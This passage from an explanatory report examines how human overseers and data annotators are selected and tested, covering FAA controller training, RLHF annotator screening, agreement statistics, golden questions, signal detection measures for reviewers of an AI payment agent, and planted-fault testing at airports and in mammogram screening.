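### What the FAA doesn't measure

GAO found that the FAA's only measurable performance goal for recruiting, hiring and training was the number of people it hires each year. It had no overall goal for reducing dropouts during hiring, and in 2025 it stopped publishing its goal for the average length of on-the-job training.

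Relying on past trends, FAA officials expected 10% to 12% of inexperienced applicants to reach the academy, but the actual share ranged from about 2% for 2022 applicants to 7% for 2019 applicants. Three databases held the application, employment and facility training records, with no common identifier for each person. Officials told GAO that they had considered comparing aptitude scores with certification but couldn't link the records. GAO's analysts had to match many records by name.

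The FAA agreed with GAO's recommendations to set measurable goals and use its data to improve the process. In its 2026 plan, the FAA promises higher completion rates each year but doesn't specify how much higher. It expects to hire 2,200 people in fiscal 2026 and to lose 743 at the academy.

The National Academies recommend setting completion targets for the academy, but also suggest that facility managers report back on how well graduates perform. That feedback would make it easier to notice if the academy was meeting its target by passing weaker students. A company that trains AI overseers would need similar feedback, because it can't tell from the pass rate alone whether its training works.

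### What makes this system possible

A controller's endorsement covers particular sectors or positions, so trainers know which routes and procedures the controller must master. The payment reviewer's job could have similar limits, but it would be much harder to write an endorsement for someone who oversees a general-purpose agent that both books travel and changes software.

Good simulators let trainees practise emergencies without endangering anyone. The FAA is installing tower simulators for 117 facilities, and the National Academies cite an FAA report that these simulators shorten training by 27%. A payment company could build a simple simulator from old invoices and known frauds, but the company would struggle to include kinds of fraud that nobody has tried yet.

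Controllers also get fast feedback. If a trainee puts two aircraft on converging paths, the instructor can see it on the screen and step in. A payment reviewer who approves a fraudulent change of bank details may not find out until the real supplier complains weeks later. Planted test items would help, because the company could tell the reviewer straight away about any they missed.

Finally, air traffic procedures are stable enough to justify long training. The rules controllers learn for keeping aircraft apart remain useful for years, and EU schemes provide for conversion training when the work changes. If the payment company replaced its agent every six months, and a reviewer took as long to requalify as a transferred American controller, the reviewer would still be training for the first version when the fourth arrived.

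## How annotators are screened and checked

An annotator can sign a contract and join a briefing for a new project within the hour, whereas an air traffic controller who changes units may need more than a year to qualify again. Developers change their models, tasks and instructions so often that long training for annotators would rarely be worthwhile, so they and their contractors rely on short entry tests and on checks of the work itself. A company could use many of the same methods for the people who oversee its AI agents, but the methods would have the same faults.

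### OpenAI's entry test in 2022

In 2022 OpenAI introduced InstructGPT, a set of language models that it had trained with RLHF to follow instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang and colleagues, 2022) explains how it chose about 40 contractors through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and Scale AI, a data company. Some of the prompts they would see were violent, sexual or political, and OpenAI wanted people who would notice harmful answers. It judged candidates in four ways:

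- Candidates flagged sensitive material in a set of prompts and answers, and researchers compared the flags with their own.
- They ranked several answers to the same prompt by overall quality, which researchers also compared with their own rankings.
- They wrote answers to a few sensitive prompts, and researchers scored these from 1 to 7.
- They named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. OpenAI wanted a team that covered many groups but could not legally hire contractors by demographic criteria.

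The researchers looked for annotators who agreed with them about 75% of the time and had a writing score of 6. They treated these as soft cut-offs and used judgement to make the final choice.

A 75% cut-off is fairly strict. In an earlier OpenAI project on summaries, researchers who compared the same pair of texts agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. The tasks were different, but some of those researchers might have missed the cut-off.

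OpenAI also hired a second group from the same suppliers without testing them, and used their ratings only to evaluate the models. The untested annotators agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for those who had passed the test. Both groups preferred InstructGPT to the older GPT-3. The test was mainly meant to find people who were better at noticing sensitive material, and it may have done so, but these results provide no evidence that it improved ordinary ratings.

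Testing whether annotators agree with researchers makes sense if annotators are supposed to extend the designers' judgement, in Coyne's terms. But the result depends on the instructions used in the test. OpenAI told annotators to put helpfulness first when they produced training data, and truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. Someone who passed under one rule could have needed retraining for the other.

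OpenAI gave no further information about annotator selection for GPT-4 and later work, according to *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers choose the values and data behind their models. One of the most detailed public accounts of an entry test for annotators is therefore over four years old and covers about 40 people.

### Anthropic's decision not to filter by agreement

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic invited experienced American workers from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, to talk with its models and choose the better of two replies. About 20 workers produced some 80% of the early data. Researchers read samples of their conversations and kept working with those who wrote well and varied their subjects.

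The researchers guessed that people who wrote well would also judge well, and writing was easier to check than judgment. They hoped that a large and varied set of ratings would be about as useful as a smaller set they had checked more thoroughly.

When Bai and colleagues later compared the workers' choices with their own, the two matched only about 63% of the time, against 50% for random choices. They call this agreement poor. Models trained on the workers' ratings still did much better than plain language models on a separate test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness.

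An employer who uses an annotation company's entry test to screen payment reviewers should not use the company's pass mark, because a reviewer's mistakes don't cancel out the way those of many annotators can.

### Professionals, AI interviews and sudden layoffs

Developers have since turned to professionals. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a feature on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, explains that a model can learn programming by trial and error because a computer can check whether code runs. A computer can't check a financial analysis or an advertisement this way, so developers pay professionals to write down what makes a good one. Many of these professionals need the work. bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) lists office workers facing layoffs, underemployed writers and recent graduates with advanced degrees.

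The Chinese feature follows a former content marketer, whom it calls Katya, who applied to the training-data company Mercor. An AI interviewer asked her specific questions about her CV. A few weeks later she received an offer, which required her to sign a contract, undergo a background check and install monitoring software on her computer. She joined several hundred people who were writing questions for a chatbot, ideal answers to them, and lists of criteria for judging other answers. Other workers then reviewed their writing.

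The project paused two days after Katya started, and a manager soon cancelled it. Mercor then offered her different work, with an online briefing 45 minutes after she signed. She had to judge conversations between a chatbot and its users, many of whom seemed to be in Malaysia and Vietnam, practising English. A marketer's experience may help in judging tone, but it is less relevant to judging what helps a language learner. Hospitals treat each kind of work as a separate privilege, partly so that people approved for one kind don't move into another without a new check.

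In September 2025 xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, asked its 1,500 annotation staff to take a series of tests on a Thursday. On Friday evening it laid off at least 500 of them, according to Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk’s Startup xAI Is Laying Off 500 Employees*, which drew on Business Insider's reporting. Reuters' *xAI Lays Off Hundreds of Generalist AI Tutors* (2025) reports that xAI was cutting generalist "AI tutors" and planned to increase its specialist tutors tenfold. That plan may not have got far, since xAI paused specialist hiring less than a year later, according to Miller's *xAI Freezes Specialist Hiring for Grok Chatbot Amid Regulatory Pressure* (2026).

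Unless xAI had already checked that its test scores predicted how well annotators did the work, it could not know that the tests identified the right people to keep. A specialist's degree needs the same check. A doctor should recognise a wrong dose more often than a generalist would, but may be no better at judging whether an answer is clear to a patient.

### Fraud, and annotators who use AI

Entry tests are of little use if the people who pass don't do the work themselves. In *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), contractors on OpenAI projects describe colleagues losing their jobs for letting AI write their answers or critiques. One called it "pretty much the one thing that will get you kicked off ASAP". Mercor, which employed two of the contractors, told Cox that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used AI for a task. These accounts show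 that this happens but not how often, because companies know only about the people they catch.

According to an internal document that Cox obtained, the contractors who review other people's work are not allowed to use AI-detection software, because it is unreliable. Instead, they look for repeated words, punctuation typical of AI and very fast work, and judge the overall pattern. The document tells them not to explain their suspicions, because an annotator who knew the signs could hide them.

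Because the list of signs is secret, a fast worker who likes dashes could lose the job without learning what to dispute. European air traffic controllers can appeal against a failed assessment. An annotation company could also allow appeals without publishing its list, for example by having the person do a few tasks on a video call.

Another contractor told Cox about choosing answers at random, or choosing the worst one to sabotage the model. This person had worked for several AI companies and may well have been able to do the job properly. An entry test might not have screened them out, because it measures what people can do when they want to pass.

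An annotator can also pass the test and then let someone else use the account. Identity checks and screen monitoring make this harder, but they are intrusive. *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the privacy group noyb filed five complaints in October 2026 about tracking and biometric checks on Outlier, Scale AI's platform for freelancers. Scale AI rejected the allegations and said that contributors agree to its practices. Regulators have not found that the company broke the law. It is hard to say how much checking would be proportionate because it is hard to establish how many annotators hand over their accounts.

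### What agreement shows

Developers often have no answer key, so they check whether annotators agree with one another. Suppose two annotators judge yes-or-no items, each is right with probability *a*, and their mistakes are unrelated. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their rate of agreement, *A*, is

*A* = *a*² + (1 − *a*)²

If each is right 80% of the time, they agree on 0.64 + 0.04 = 68% of items. Agreement of 68% may therefore look worse than it is. The formula also works backwards:

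*a* = (1 + √(2*A* − 1)) ÷ 2

If every InstructGPT comparison had one right answer, the annotators' 72.6% agreement would imply that they were right about 84% of the time. This assumes that they did better than chance, since two people who read a scale backwards and are right only 20% of the time would also agree on 68% of items.

Shared mistakes cause more trouble because they raise agreement without raising accuracy. Throughout the table below, each annotator gets an average of 80 out of 100 items right, but there are some items that both are certain to get wrong.

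| Items that fool both annotators | Accuracy of each | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 100 | 80% | 68% |
| 10 of 100 | 80% | 82% |
| 20 of 100 | 80% | 100% |

In the last row, a manager would see perfect agreement even though a fifth of the answers were wrong. Anthropic's early data show a plausible way for such mistakes to arise. Bai and colleagues report that workers often preferred answers with broken web links, although the researchers had told them that "lying isn't helpful". An answer with links looks well researched to most people who don't click on them.

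Agreement is even less informative when one answer is rare. Two payment reviewers who approve everything agree on every proposal and stop no faulty payments. Cohen's kappa, a common statistic, corrects for agreement that would arise by chance. Suppose two reviewers each stop 10 payments out of 1,000 but never the same one. They agree on 98% of payments, but two people who each stopped 1% at random would agree about as often, so kappa is about zero. Kappa can't correct for mistakes that both reviewers make. *Common Law Annotations* (Lee, DeLucia and colleagues, 2023) points out that high agreement is not enough to make annotations valid or reproducible.

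The question annotators are asked also affects how often they agree. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), annotators who gave one overall preference between two answers agreed 61.65% of the time. When they judged helpfulness and safety separately, agreement was 69.00% on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety. A company that dismisses annotators for low agreement may therefore be blaming them for a badly designed question.

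Asking several people about each item helps if their mistakes are mostly unrelated. In OpenAI's earlier summary project, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon and colleagues, 2020), one annotator agreed with researchers 72% of the time, and the majority of three did so 77% of the time. If annotators and researchers were all equally accurate and made independent mistakes, the majority would agree with researchers about 78% of the time. The annotators' mistakes therefore seem to have been largely independent, though this comparison would not reveal mistakes they shared with the researchers.

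Stiennon and colleagues tried leaving out workers who agreed less with researchers, but the resulting models were no better. Their filtering usually made the reward model less accurate. The excluded workers may have been wrong more often, but their ratings still contained useful information.

### Estimating error rates without an answer key

A majority vote gives a careless annotator as much weight as a careful one. In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method that estimates each person's error rates even when nobody knows the right answers. Their example came from medicine, where several anaesthetists had judged the same patients' fitness for an anaesthetic. The method works as follows:

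1. Guess the right answer to each item, for example by taking the majority's.
2. Treat these guesses as a temporary answer key, and estimate how often each person gives each wrong answer.
3. Use those error rates to work out how probable each answer is, with more weight on people who seem accurate.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the estimates stop changing.

This can work because annotators' accuracy affects how often they agree with each other. Suppose Ana and Ben agree on 74% of yes-or-no items, Ana and Carla on 66%, and Ben and Carla on 62%. Ana agrees with each of the others more than they agree with each other, which suggests she makes the fewest mistakes. If their mistakes are unrelated and each does better than chance, only one set of accuracies fits these figures: 90% for Ana, 80% for Ben and 70% for Carla.

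The estimates can overturn a majority vote. If Ana says yes and two annotators with 60% accuracy say no, Ana is right four times out of five. The method can also use answers from a saboteur who always picks the worst option, because it can learn to reverse their choices. It gives almost no weight to someone who picks at random.

Estimating annotators' accuracy from their agreement with one another fails when many of them make the same mistake. For example, if nine generalists and one pharmacist rate answers about medicines, and the generalists tend to prefer a fluent answer with the wrong dose, the method will treat the generalists' preference as correct and rate the pharmacist as error-prone. Adding more generalists would increase the method's statistical confidence in the wrong answer.

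The method also needs several people to judge the same items. Stiennon and colleagues usually collected one rating per comparison to cover more comparisons, and the method can't be used on such data. Rare faults are a problem even when there is enough overlap. If three payment reviewers check the same 1,000 proposals, the estimate of how often each reviewer misses a fault depends on about five faulty proposals.

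When annotators report a community's views, the method treats a minority's consistent disagreement as a high error rate.

### Golden questions and bonuses

Companies can avoid some of these problems with golden questions, whose answers they already know. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) analyses what happens when pay depends on the results.

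In the model, a company wants careful ratings but can't observe an annotator's effort, and the annotator prefers to exert less of it. The company pays a base amount plus a bonus if the annotator does well enough on *n* golden questions. The annotator knows these terms and chooses the level of effort that best balances expected pay against effort.

More questions make the test more precise. If an annotator's effort stayed fixed above the required level, the chance of an undeserved failure would fall exponentially with the number of questions, *n*. But annotators can respond to a more precise test by working only just hard enough to pass, which keeps them close to the threshold, where luck still affects the result. Liu and colleagues prove that, with the best contract of this kind, uncertainty about who gets the bonus shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(*n* log *n*). Going from 25 questions to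 100 would cut it by a factor of about 2.4.

Liu and colleagues suggest using between a few tens of test questions and about a hundred, and use the model to derive two criteria for choosing them. The answer should be nearly certain, because a wrong answer to a debatable question doesn't show carelessness. The question should also look like the rest of the work, or annotators will make an effort only on the test questions. To find such questions, they use a reward model, a program that predicts which of two answers people will prefer, and pick the pairs on which its prediction is most confident. Human experts can then remove unsuitable pairs.

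These criteria conflict somewhat. Questions with nearly certain answers tend to be easy, so an annotator may pass them all and still do badly on difficult ones. A reward model learns from earlier annotators. If many of them were fooled by broken links, the model could select a golden question with high confidence in the wrong answer, and the company would pay annotators a bonus for repeating the mistake.

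The researchers tested their questions on 90 people recruited through Prolific, a website for online studies. Participants chose the safer of two answers in nine tasks, two of which were golden questions. Half the participants saw golden questions that looked like ordinary tasks, while the rest saw the same two questions with an added instruction to select a particular response. Everyone could earn a bonus worth half the base payment by answering both golden questions correctly.

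| Type of golden question | Accuracy on the other seven tasks, if both golden answers were right | Accuracy if at least one was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Looked like ordinary work | 92.2% | 81.1% |
| Contained an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% |

The ordinary-looking questions separated careful from careless annotators slightly better, with a gap of 11 percentage points instead of 7. With 45 people in each group and seven other tasks per person, that difference could easily be due to chance. Everyone was offered the bonus, so the experiment doesn't show whether it made people more careful. The other seven tasks also had fairly clear answers.

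Two golden questions are too few to judge an individual. Someone who picks at random gets both right a quarter of the time. If annotators had to get at least nine of ten questions right, someone picking at random would pass about 1% of the time, and an annotator with 95% accuracy would pass about 91% of the time.

*How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes checking whether annotators are consistent with themselves, because a mismatch with an expert doesn't show carelessness when the two legitimately prefer different answers. For example, if someone with settled views picks at random one time in five and sees the same comparisons twice, they should repeat their own choice about 82% of the time, compared with half the time for someone who always picks at random.

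### Removing inconsistent annotators

Many people don't have settled views about what they rate. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for contradictions in two collections of ratings on a 100-point scale. One annotator rated the same chatbot reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another rated a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor as 100 for harm, but rated a differently worded request for much the same thing as 0.

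In PluriHarms, a collection of judgements about how harmful prompts are, the more consistent half of annotators rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half did. When the researchers removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6% of prompts. A seemingly routine check for consistency could therefore make a developer's model noticeably stricter.

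Part of this change may come from removing noise. People who pick numbers at random average about 50, so if careful annotators rate a dangerous prompt at 80, random raters pull the average down, and removing them brings it back up.

A consistency filter may also remove people with reasonable opinions. An annotator who rates almost everything at 95 is less likely to contradict themselves than one who uses the whole scale, so the filter could favour harsh annotators over thoughtful ones. Ghafouri and colleagues counted a gap of at least 15 points between similar prompts as an inconsistency, even though four of the seven pairs they used in PluriHarms differed enough that one prompt deserved a higher rating. If the filter penalises those gaps, it will remove some people for making a sensible distinction.

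Annotators' demographics, politics and psychological traits explained little or none of their inconsistency. This is some evidence that the filter doesn't exclude one social group, but it also means that developers can't use people's backgrounds to screen out inconsistent annotators. The filter might still exclude people with a lenient view of harm, who could come from any group.

A developer could tell careless annotators from lenient ones by adding plainly harmless prompts, since only careless annotators would rate some of them as harmful. Until someone has done this, it seems best to publish results with and without the consistency filter, especially if the ratings are meant to show what the public finds harmful. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still unknown whether filtering by consistency improves the reward model.

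### Working conditions that shift everyone's ratings

The same working conditions could affect all annotators, even if each one is consistent. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that long exposure to distressing material might change which answers annotators prefer. They present this as a hypothesis and don't claim it has affected any particular model.

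Suppose that rested annotators prefer the more emotional of two answers half the time, and distressed ones prefer it 70% of the time. If distressed annotators produce 40% of the ratings, the emotional answer wins 58% of comparisons. Collecting more ratings under the same conditions would measure that 58% more precisely but wouldn't bring it back to 50%. If all the annotators were distressed, they would agree with one another more often, so an agreement check would make the data look better.

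Most public evidence of strain comes from people who label harmful content, and much less is known about those who compare ordinary chatbot answers. The usual datasets also leave out what annotators saw earlier, how long they had worked and whether they had taken breaks. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk therefore propose an audit in which researchers would measure features of publicly available models' replies, such as how quickly and strongly they validate a user's feelings, and compare the results with predictions made in advance.

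Such an audit could show that a model has an unusual style, but tired annotators are only one possible cause. A developer could test this cause more directly by mixing the same comparisons into annotators' work before and after a week of distressing material, and doing the same for a second group that spends the week on ordinary material. If only the first group's preferences changed, the distressing material would be the likely explanation.

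## How to measure whether an overseer catches errors

A company that plants faults in its reviewer's queue knows the right answers, so it can count how many of the faults the reviewer stops and how many sound payments the reviewer stops by mistake. It doesn't have to estimate accuracy from how often people agree, as developers often do with annotators.

Catching errors is one way for an overseer to reduce harm. Gaube and colleagues also describe handover, in which a person takes control when the system fails, and synergy, in which the person and the system do better together than either does alone. A handover test would probably need a simulator, and a synergy test would have to measure the person and the system both separately and together. Planted faults suit the payment reviewer, whose job is to approve or stop what the agent proposes.

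### Hits, misses and false alarms

*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies signal detection theory to oversight. Psychologists use it to study how people pick out a faint signal, such as a quiet tone, from background noise. For an overseer, the signal is a faulty output, which may be inaccurate or unfair.

Every decision has one of four outcomes:

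| | Reviewer stops the payment | Reviewer approves the payment |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty payment | Hit | Miss |
| Sound payment | False alarm | Correct approval |

The hit rate, *H*, is the share of faulty payments that the reviewer stops. The false-alarm rate, *F*, is the share of sound payments that the reviewer stops.

If a reviewer with *H* = 0.90 and *F* = 0.05 checks 10,000 payments, of which 50 are faulty, they would catch 45 of the faulty payments and miss 5. They would also stop about 498 of the 9,950 sound ones, so colleagues who follow up on the stops would find a fault only about 8% of the time.

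This reviewer is right about 95% of the time. Someone who approves everything without reading it is right 99.5% of the time, so a manager who judged reviewers by accuracy would prefer that person.

Only 8% of the stops are justified, mainly because faults are so rare. For half of them to be justified, the reviewer would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 0.45% without missing any more faults.

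### Skill and caution

A reviewer can raise their hit rate, the share of faulty payments they stop, by stopping more payments overall, without becoming more skilled. Signal detection theory therefore separates sensitivity (how well someone tells faulty payments from sound ones) from the criterion (how much evidence they need before stopping a payment).

The theory assumes that each payment gives the reviewer some amount of evidence that it is faulty. These amounts form a bell curve for sound payments and another, with the same width but a higher average, for faulty ones. The reviewer stops every payment whose evidence exceeds a threshold.

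The function *z* turns a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Half the curve lies below the middle, so *z*(0.50) = 0. Similarly, *z*(0.90) is about 1.28 and *z*(0.05) is about −1.64. The two measures are:

sensitivity: *d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

criterion: *c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

Sensitivity, *d*′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves. For the reviewer above, *d*′ = 1.28 + 1.64, or about 2.93 using the unrounded values. Someone who stops payments at random has a *d*′ of zero, however many they stop. The criterion, *c*, is the threshold's distance from the midpoint between the curves. A positive *c* means the person is reluctant to stop payments. The reviewer's *c* is 0.18, which is close to neutral.

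The table below keeps *d*′ at 2.93 and moves only the threshold. The counts are for the same 10,000 payments.

| Reviewer's habit | *c* | Faults caught | Faults missed | Sound payments stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops a payment at the slightest doubt | −0.50 | 49 | 1 | 1,669 |
| As in the example | 0.18 | 45 | 5 | 498 |
| Stops a payment only when fairly sure | 1.00 | 34 | 16 | 69 |

The best threshold depends on what each kind of mistake costs. If a missed fault costs €2,000 on average and a false alarm costs €10 in staff time, mistakes cost about €19,200 with the lowest threshold, €15,000 with the middle one and €32,800 with the highest. The lowest threshold becomes the cheapest of the three if a missed fault costs €20,000, and the highest becomes the cheapest if a missed fault costs €200.

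The company also needs to know why a reviewer misses faults. A reviewer with a low *d*′ may need training or better documents. One with a good *d*′ and a high *c* can already tell faulty work from sound work, and may only need a manager to say that the company will accept more false alarms.

The model is a simplification because it assumes that the evidence for faulty payments forms one bell curve. If duplicate invoices are easy to spot but forged bank details are very hard to spot, the evidence would form two humps, and a single *d*′ would describe neither kind of fault well.

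### How an AI system can move the threshold

Benk and Miller (2026) used these measures in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* to study how AI advice changes people's decisions. They asked 290 people to judge whether a set of 16 words contained a certain theme. Some participants had no help. Others saw recommendations from an AI system that was right 70% of the time, in some cases with explanations or tools for exploring alternatives. Another group could explore the evidence but received no recommendation.

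Overall accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups, but participants who saw recommendations accepted a theme on less evidence, with a criterion 0.19 to 0.34 lower than that of people without AI. The group that explored evidence without a recommendation showed no significant shift in criterion. Participants who knew more about this kind of puzzle were better at telling real themes from false ones, but their knowledge had no effect on the criterion.

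Each person made only 20 judgements, so the experiment could have missed modest differences in accuracy or sensitivity. The participants were also members of the public, and knowing a lot about word puzzles is very different from having professional expertise. Still, the result is a good reason to test payment reviewers on the screen they will use at work. A new screen that displays "recommended: approve" more prominently could change which mistakes they make without changing their accuracy.

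### How many faults an exam needs

If a company wants to be 95% confident that a reviewer catches at least 90% of faults, the simplest exam is to plant 29 faults and require the reviewer to catch them all. A reviewer who catches exactly 90% of faults would pass with probability 0.9²⁹, or about 4.7%, and a weaker one would pass less often.

Most people who are better than the standard also fail the exam. A reviewer who catches 95% of faults passes with probability 0.95²⁹, or about 23%. The company can allow some misses, but must then plant more faults to stay equally confident.

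| Planted faults | Misses allowed | Chance of passing if *H* = 0.90 | If *H* = 0.95 | If *H* = 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 0 | 5% | 23% | 56% |
| 46 | 1 | 5% | 32% | 77% |
| 61 | 2 | 5% | 41% | 88% |
| 180 | 11 | 5% | 81% | over 99% |

On a smaller exam, a reviewer can more easily pass with a true catch rate well below the pass mark. Suppose the pass mark is 18 of 20 planted faults, or 90%. A reviewer who catches exactly 18 has shown, with 95% confidence, only that they catch at least about 72% of faults. Someone who catches 80% of faults on average would pass about one time in five.

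Waiting for natural faults is slow. If one payment in 200 has a fault, a reviewer would have to check about 5,800 payments to see 29 faults, which is nearly five weeks' work at 30 payments an hour. Someone would also have to recheck every approved payment to find the faults the reviewer missed.

The exam needs sound payments too, because a reviewer who stops everything would catch all 29 faults. A reviewer would have to approve 59 sound payments without a false alarm to show with 95% confidence that their false-alarm rate is no higher than 5%, and 149 to show that it is no higher than 2%. Sound payments are plentiful, so the company can use several hundred and allow a few mistakes.

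A pass is weaker evidence of skill if reviewers can retake the exam. A reviewer who catches exactly 90% of faults has about a 5% chance of passing the 29-fault exam on one attempt, but a 21% chance of passing at least once in five attempts. Reusing the same faults would weaken the evidence further, because the reviewer could remember them.

### Faults that cost more than others

An exam with 29 faults might contain 20 duplicate invoices, 5 misread amounts and 4 fraudulent changes of bank details. A reviewer who misses all four frauds scores 25 out of 29, the same as one who misses four duplicates. Missing the duplicates may matter much less, because an honest supplier will usually return a double payment and a fraudster won't.

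Separate pass marks for each kind of fault seem clearer than a single score weighted by the money at stake, which one large fraud might decide. They also require the company to plant more of the serious faults than would occur naturally. With only four frauds in the exam, a reviewer who normally catches 80% of frauds would catch all four about 41% of the time. The company needs 29 frauds if it wants the same assurance about fraud as about faults in general.

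The right pass mark depends on whether it is worse to appoint a weak reviewer or to reject a good one. A company that struggles to find reviewers might accept a lower mark for payments under €500, where mistakes cost little, and keep the strict one for large transfers. Hospitals similarly allow a doctor to perform some procedures but not others. Testing borderline candidates on another batch of new faults would be fairer than deciding on the basis of one miss, provided that the company sets the rules for the retest in advance.

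### Why an exam full of faults flatters people

People miss more targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an early experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched images for a target. They missed 7% of targets when 50% of the images contained one, and 30% when 1% did.

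*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed much more evidence before they reported one. Their criterion for reporting a target shifted by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, while their sensitivity didn't change significantly. The shift was not reliably smaller for professionals, such as radiologists and airport screeners, than for novices.

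A payment reviewer could do well in an exam and badly at work with the same skill. If half the exam payments are faulty, a reviewer with a *d*′ of 2.93 might adopt a neutral threshold and catch 93% of the faults. If their threshold then rises to *c* = 1 in ordinary work, where almost all payments are sound, they will catch only 68%.

The size of the real drop is uncertain. Most of the experiments included targets in 2–5% of cases, and few went below 1%, whereas only 0.5% of the payments in the example are faulty. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, possibly because researchers were more likely to publish striking results. The experiments also tested visual search, which differs somewhat from comparing an invoice with a contract.

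Feedback after every decision made the shift larger. Caruso and colleagues suggest that people learn how rare targets are when they are repeatedly told they were right to report no target. A payment screen that showed a green tick after each correct approval could have the same effect.

An exam can reduce the problem by making faults rarer. If the company planted 29 faults among 1,000 payments, the exam would take about 33 hours at 30 payments an hour. Few candidates would sit through that in an exam room, so spreading the faults over a week or more of ordinary work would make more sense. The reviewer would still see several times as many faults as usual, so the result would probably still somewhat overstate how well the reviewer catches faults.

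### Planted threats at airports

Airports have long tested baggage screeners this way. Threat image projection (TIP) typically adds a stored image of a weapon to the X-rays of 1–4% of bags. When screeners suspect a threat, they press a button, and the system immediately shows whether it was a projected image. If it was, they check the bag again without the image; otherwise, staff examine the bag more closely.

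In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed nearly 1.2 million projected threat images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They wanted to know how many images it takes to distinguish good screeners from weak ones. They measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people rather than from luck, including how difficult each person's images happened to be. A reliability of 0.7 is a common minimum, but a test with consequences for individuals, such as compulsory retraining, should reach at least 0.8.

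To estimate reliability, Buser and colleagues divided each screener's images into two groups and checked whether people who did well on one group also did well on the other. They then confirmed that a standard formula predicts how reliability grows with the number of images. If a test has reliability *r*, a test *k* times as long has reliability

*kr* ÷ [1 + (*k* − 1)*r*]

On average, a screener had to see 125 projected images for a reliability of 0.7, 214 for 0.8 and 481 for 0.9. Screeners saw an average of 345 in six months, so the airport could identify weak performers with reasonable confidence about twice a year.

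By the same formula, 29 images would give a reliability of only about 0.35. The figure would differ for payment reviewers, depending on how much their skill varies. Catching all 29 planted faults can show that a reviewer meets a minimum standard, but 29 faults are too few for the company to rank its reviewers.

The test became less informative as scores rose. Reaching a reliability of 0.7 took 93 images in the first half-year and 189 in the eighth. By then the average hit rate had risen to around 90%, which left little room for good screeners' scores to differ. Screeners may have become more skilled, or they may have learned to recognize the images, since the airport had to replace only about a tenth of them each year. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing the easiest images when the average hit rate approaches 90%.

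TIP scores were also somewhat associated with finding real objects. The airport regularly sent people through security with hidden weapons or imitation bombs, and screeners found the object in 79% of 1,184 of these covert tests. A screener whose TIP hit rate was one standard deviation higher had 48% better odds of finding it. If an average screener had a 79% chance, that screener would have a chance of about 85%.

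This evidence is useful but only partly a forecast, because Buser and colleagues used TIP results from the six months before and the six months after each covert test. Earlier research by Mitroff and colleagues was less encouraging, finding a correlation of 0.31 between TIP and covert test results in one data set and none in another.

Screeners can sometimes recognise a projected image as fake. When Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners to rate 600 images, the screeners found 34% unrealistic in some way. The share was 65% for threats projected onto loose items in a tray, such as a shoe or a jacket, but 8% for threats projected onto bags. An image in which a gun seems to pass through the heel of a shoe tests whether a screener can spot bad editing. Planted invoices could have similar flaws, for example if an employee made them all on the same afternoon and numbered them consecutively.

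The usual form of TIP also records only hits and misses. A screener who presses the button at every dark shape will score well, so a high score may reflect this habit rather than skill. Some systems for checked baggage insert complete images of bags, including harmless ones, so they can also measure false alarms.

### Planted faults can train people as well as test them

Planted targets may also help people find the real ones. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked 102 students to look for a letter T among similar shapes. Only 10% of the ordinary displays contained a T. The students found more of these Ts when the researchers added 50 displays with known answers and gave feedback on them. The benefit was about the same for students who saw the added displays throughout the task and those who saw them in one block.

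In a second experiment, participants looked for a T or an O, and the benefit for each letter depended on how often it appeared in the extra displays. If the payment company planted only duplicate invoices, the reviewer might become better at finding duplicates but no better at finding fraud. Their test scores would then rise, and the company could wrongly conclude that they had improved at the whole job.

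A company could also spend the money on a second reviewer. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that in a breast-screening task, inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen the images. But a second reviewer would cost more per payment and wouldn't give the company known answers to measure either person against.

### Test sets for mammogram readers

British mammogram readers take a separate test rather than being tested with cases planted in their ordinary work. Everyone who reads screening mammograms in the UK must take part in a scheme called PERFORMS, which gives them a set of 60 difficult cases twice a year (Chen, James and colleagues, 2023, *Can a specificity-focused PERFORMS case set affect the performance of breast screening*). Typically about 35% of the cases are cancers, whereas readers in England find about eight cancers per 1,000 women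 in real screening.

A study compared the test scores of 452 readers in England with their real work between 2013 and 2016. Readers who found more cancers in the test also tended to find more in practice, but the correlation was only 0.18. The correlation was 0.15 for how often they recalled women for further examination and 0.26 for the share of recalled women who had cancer.

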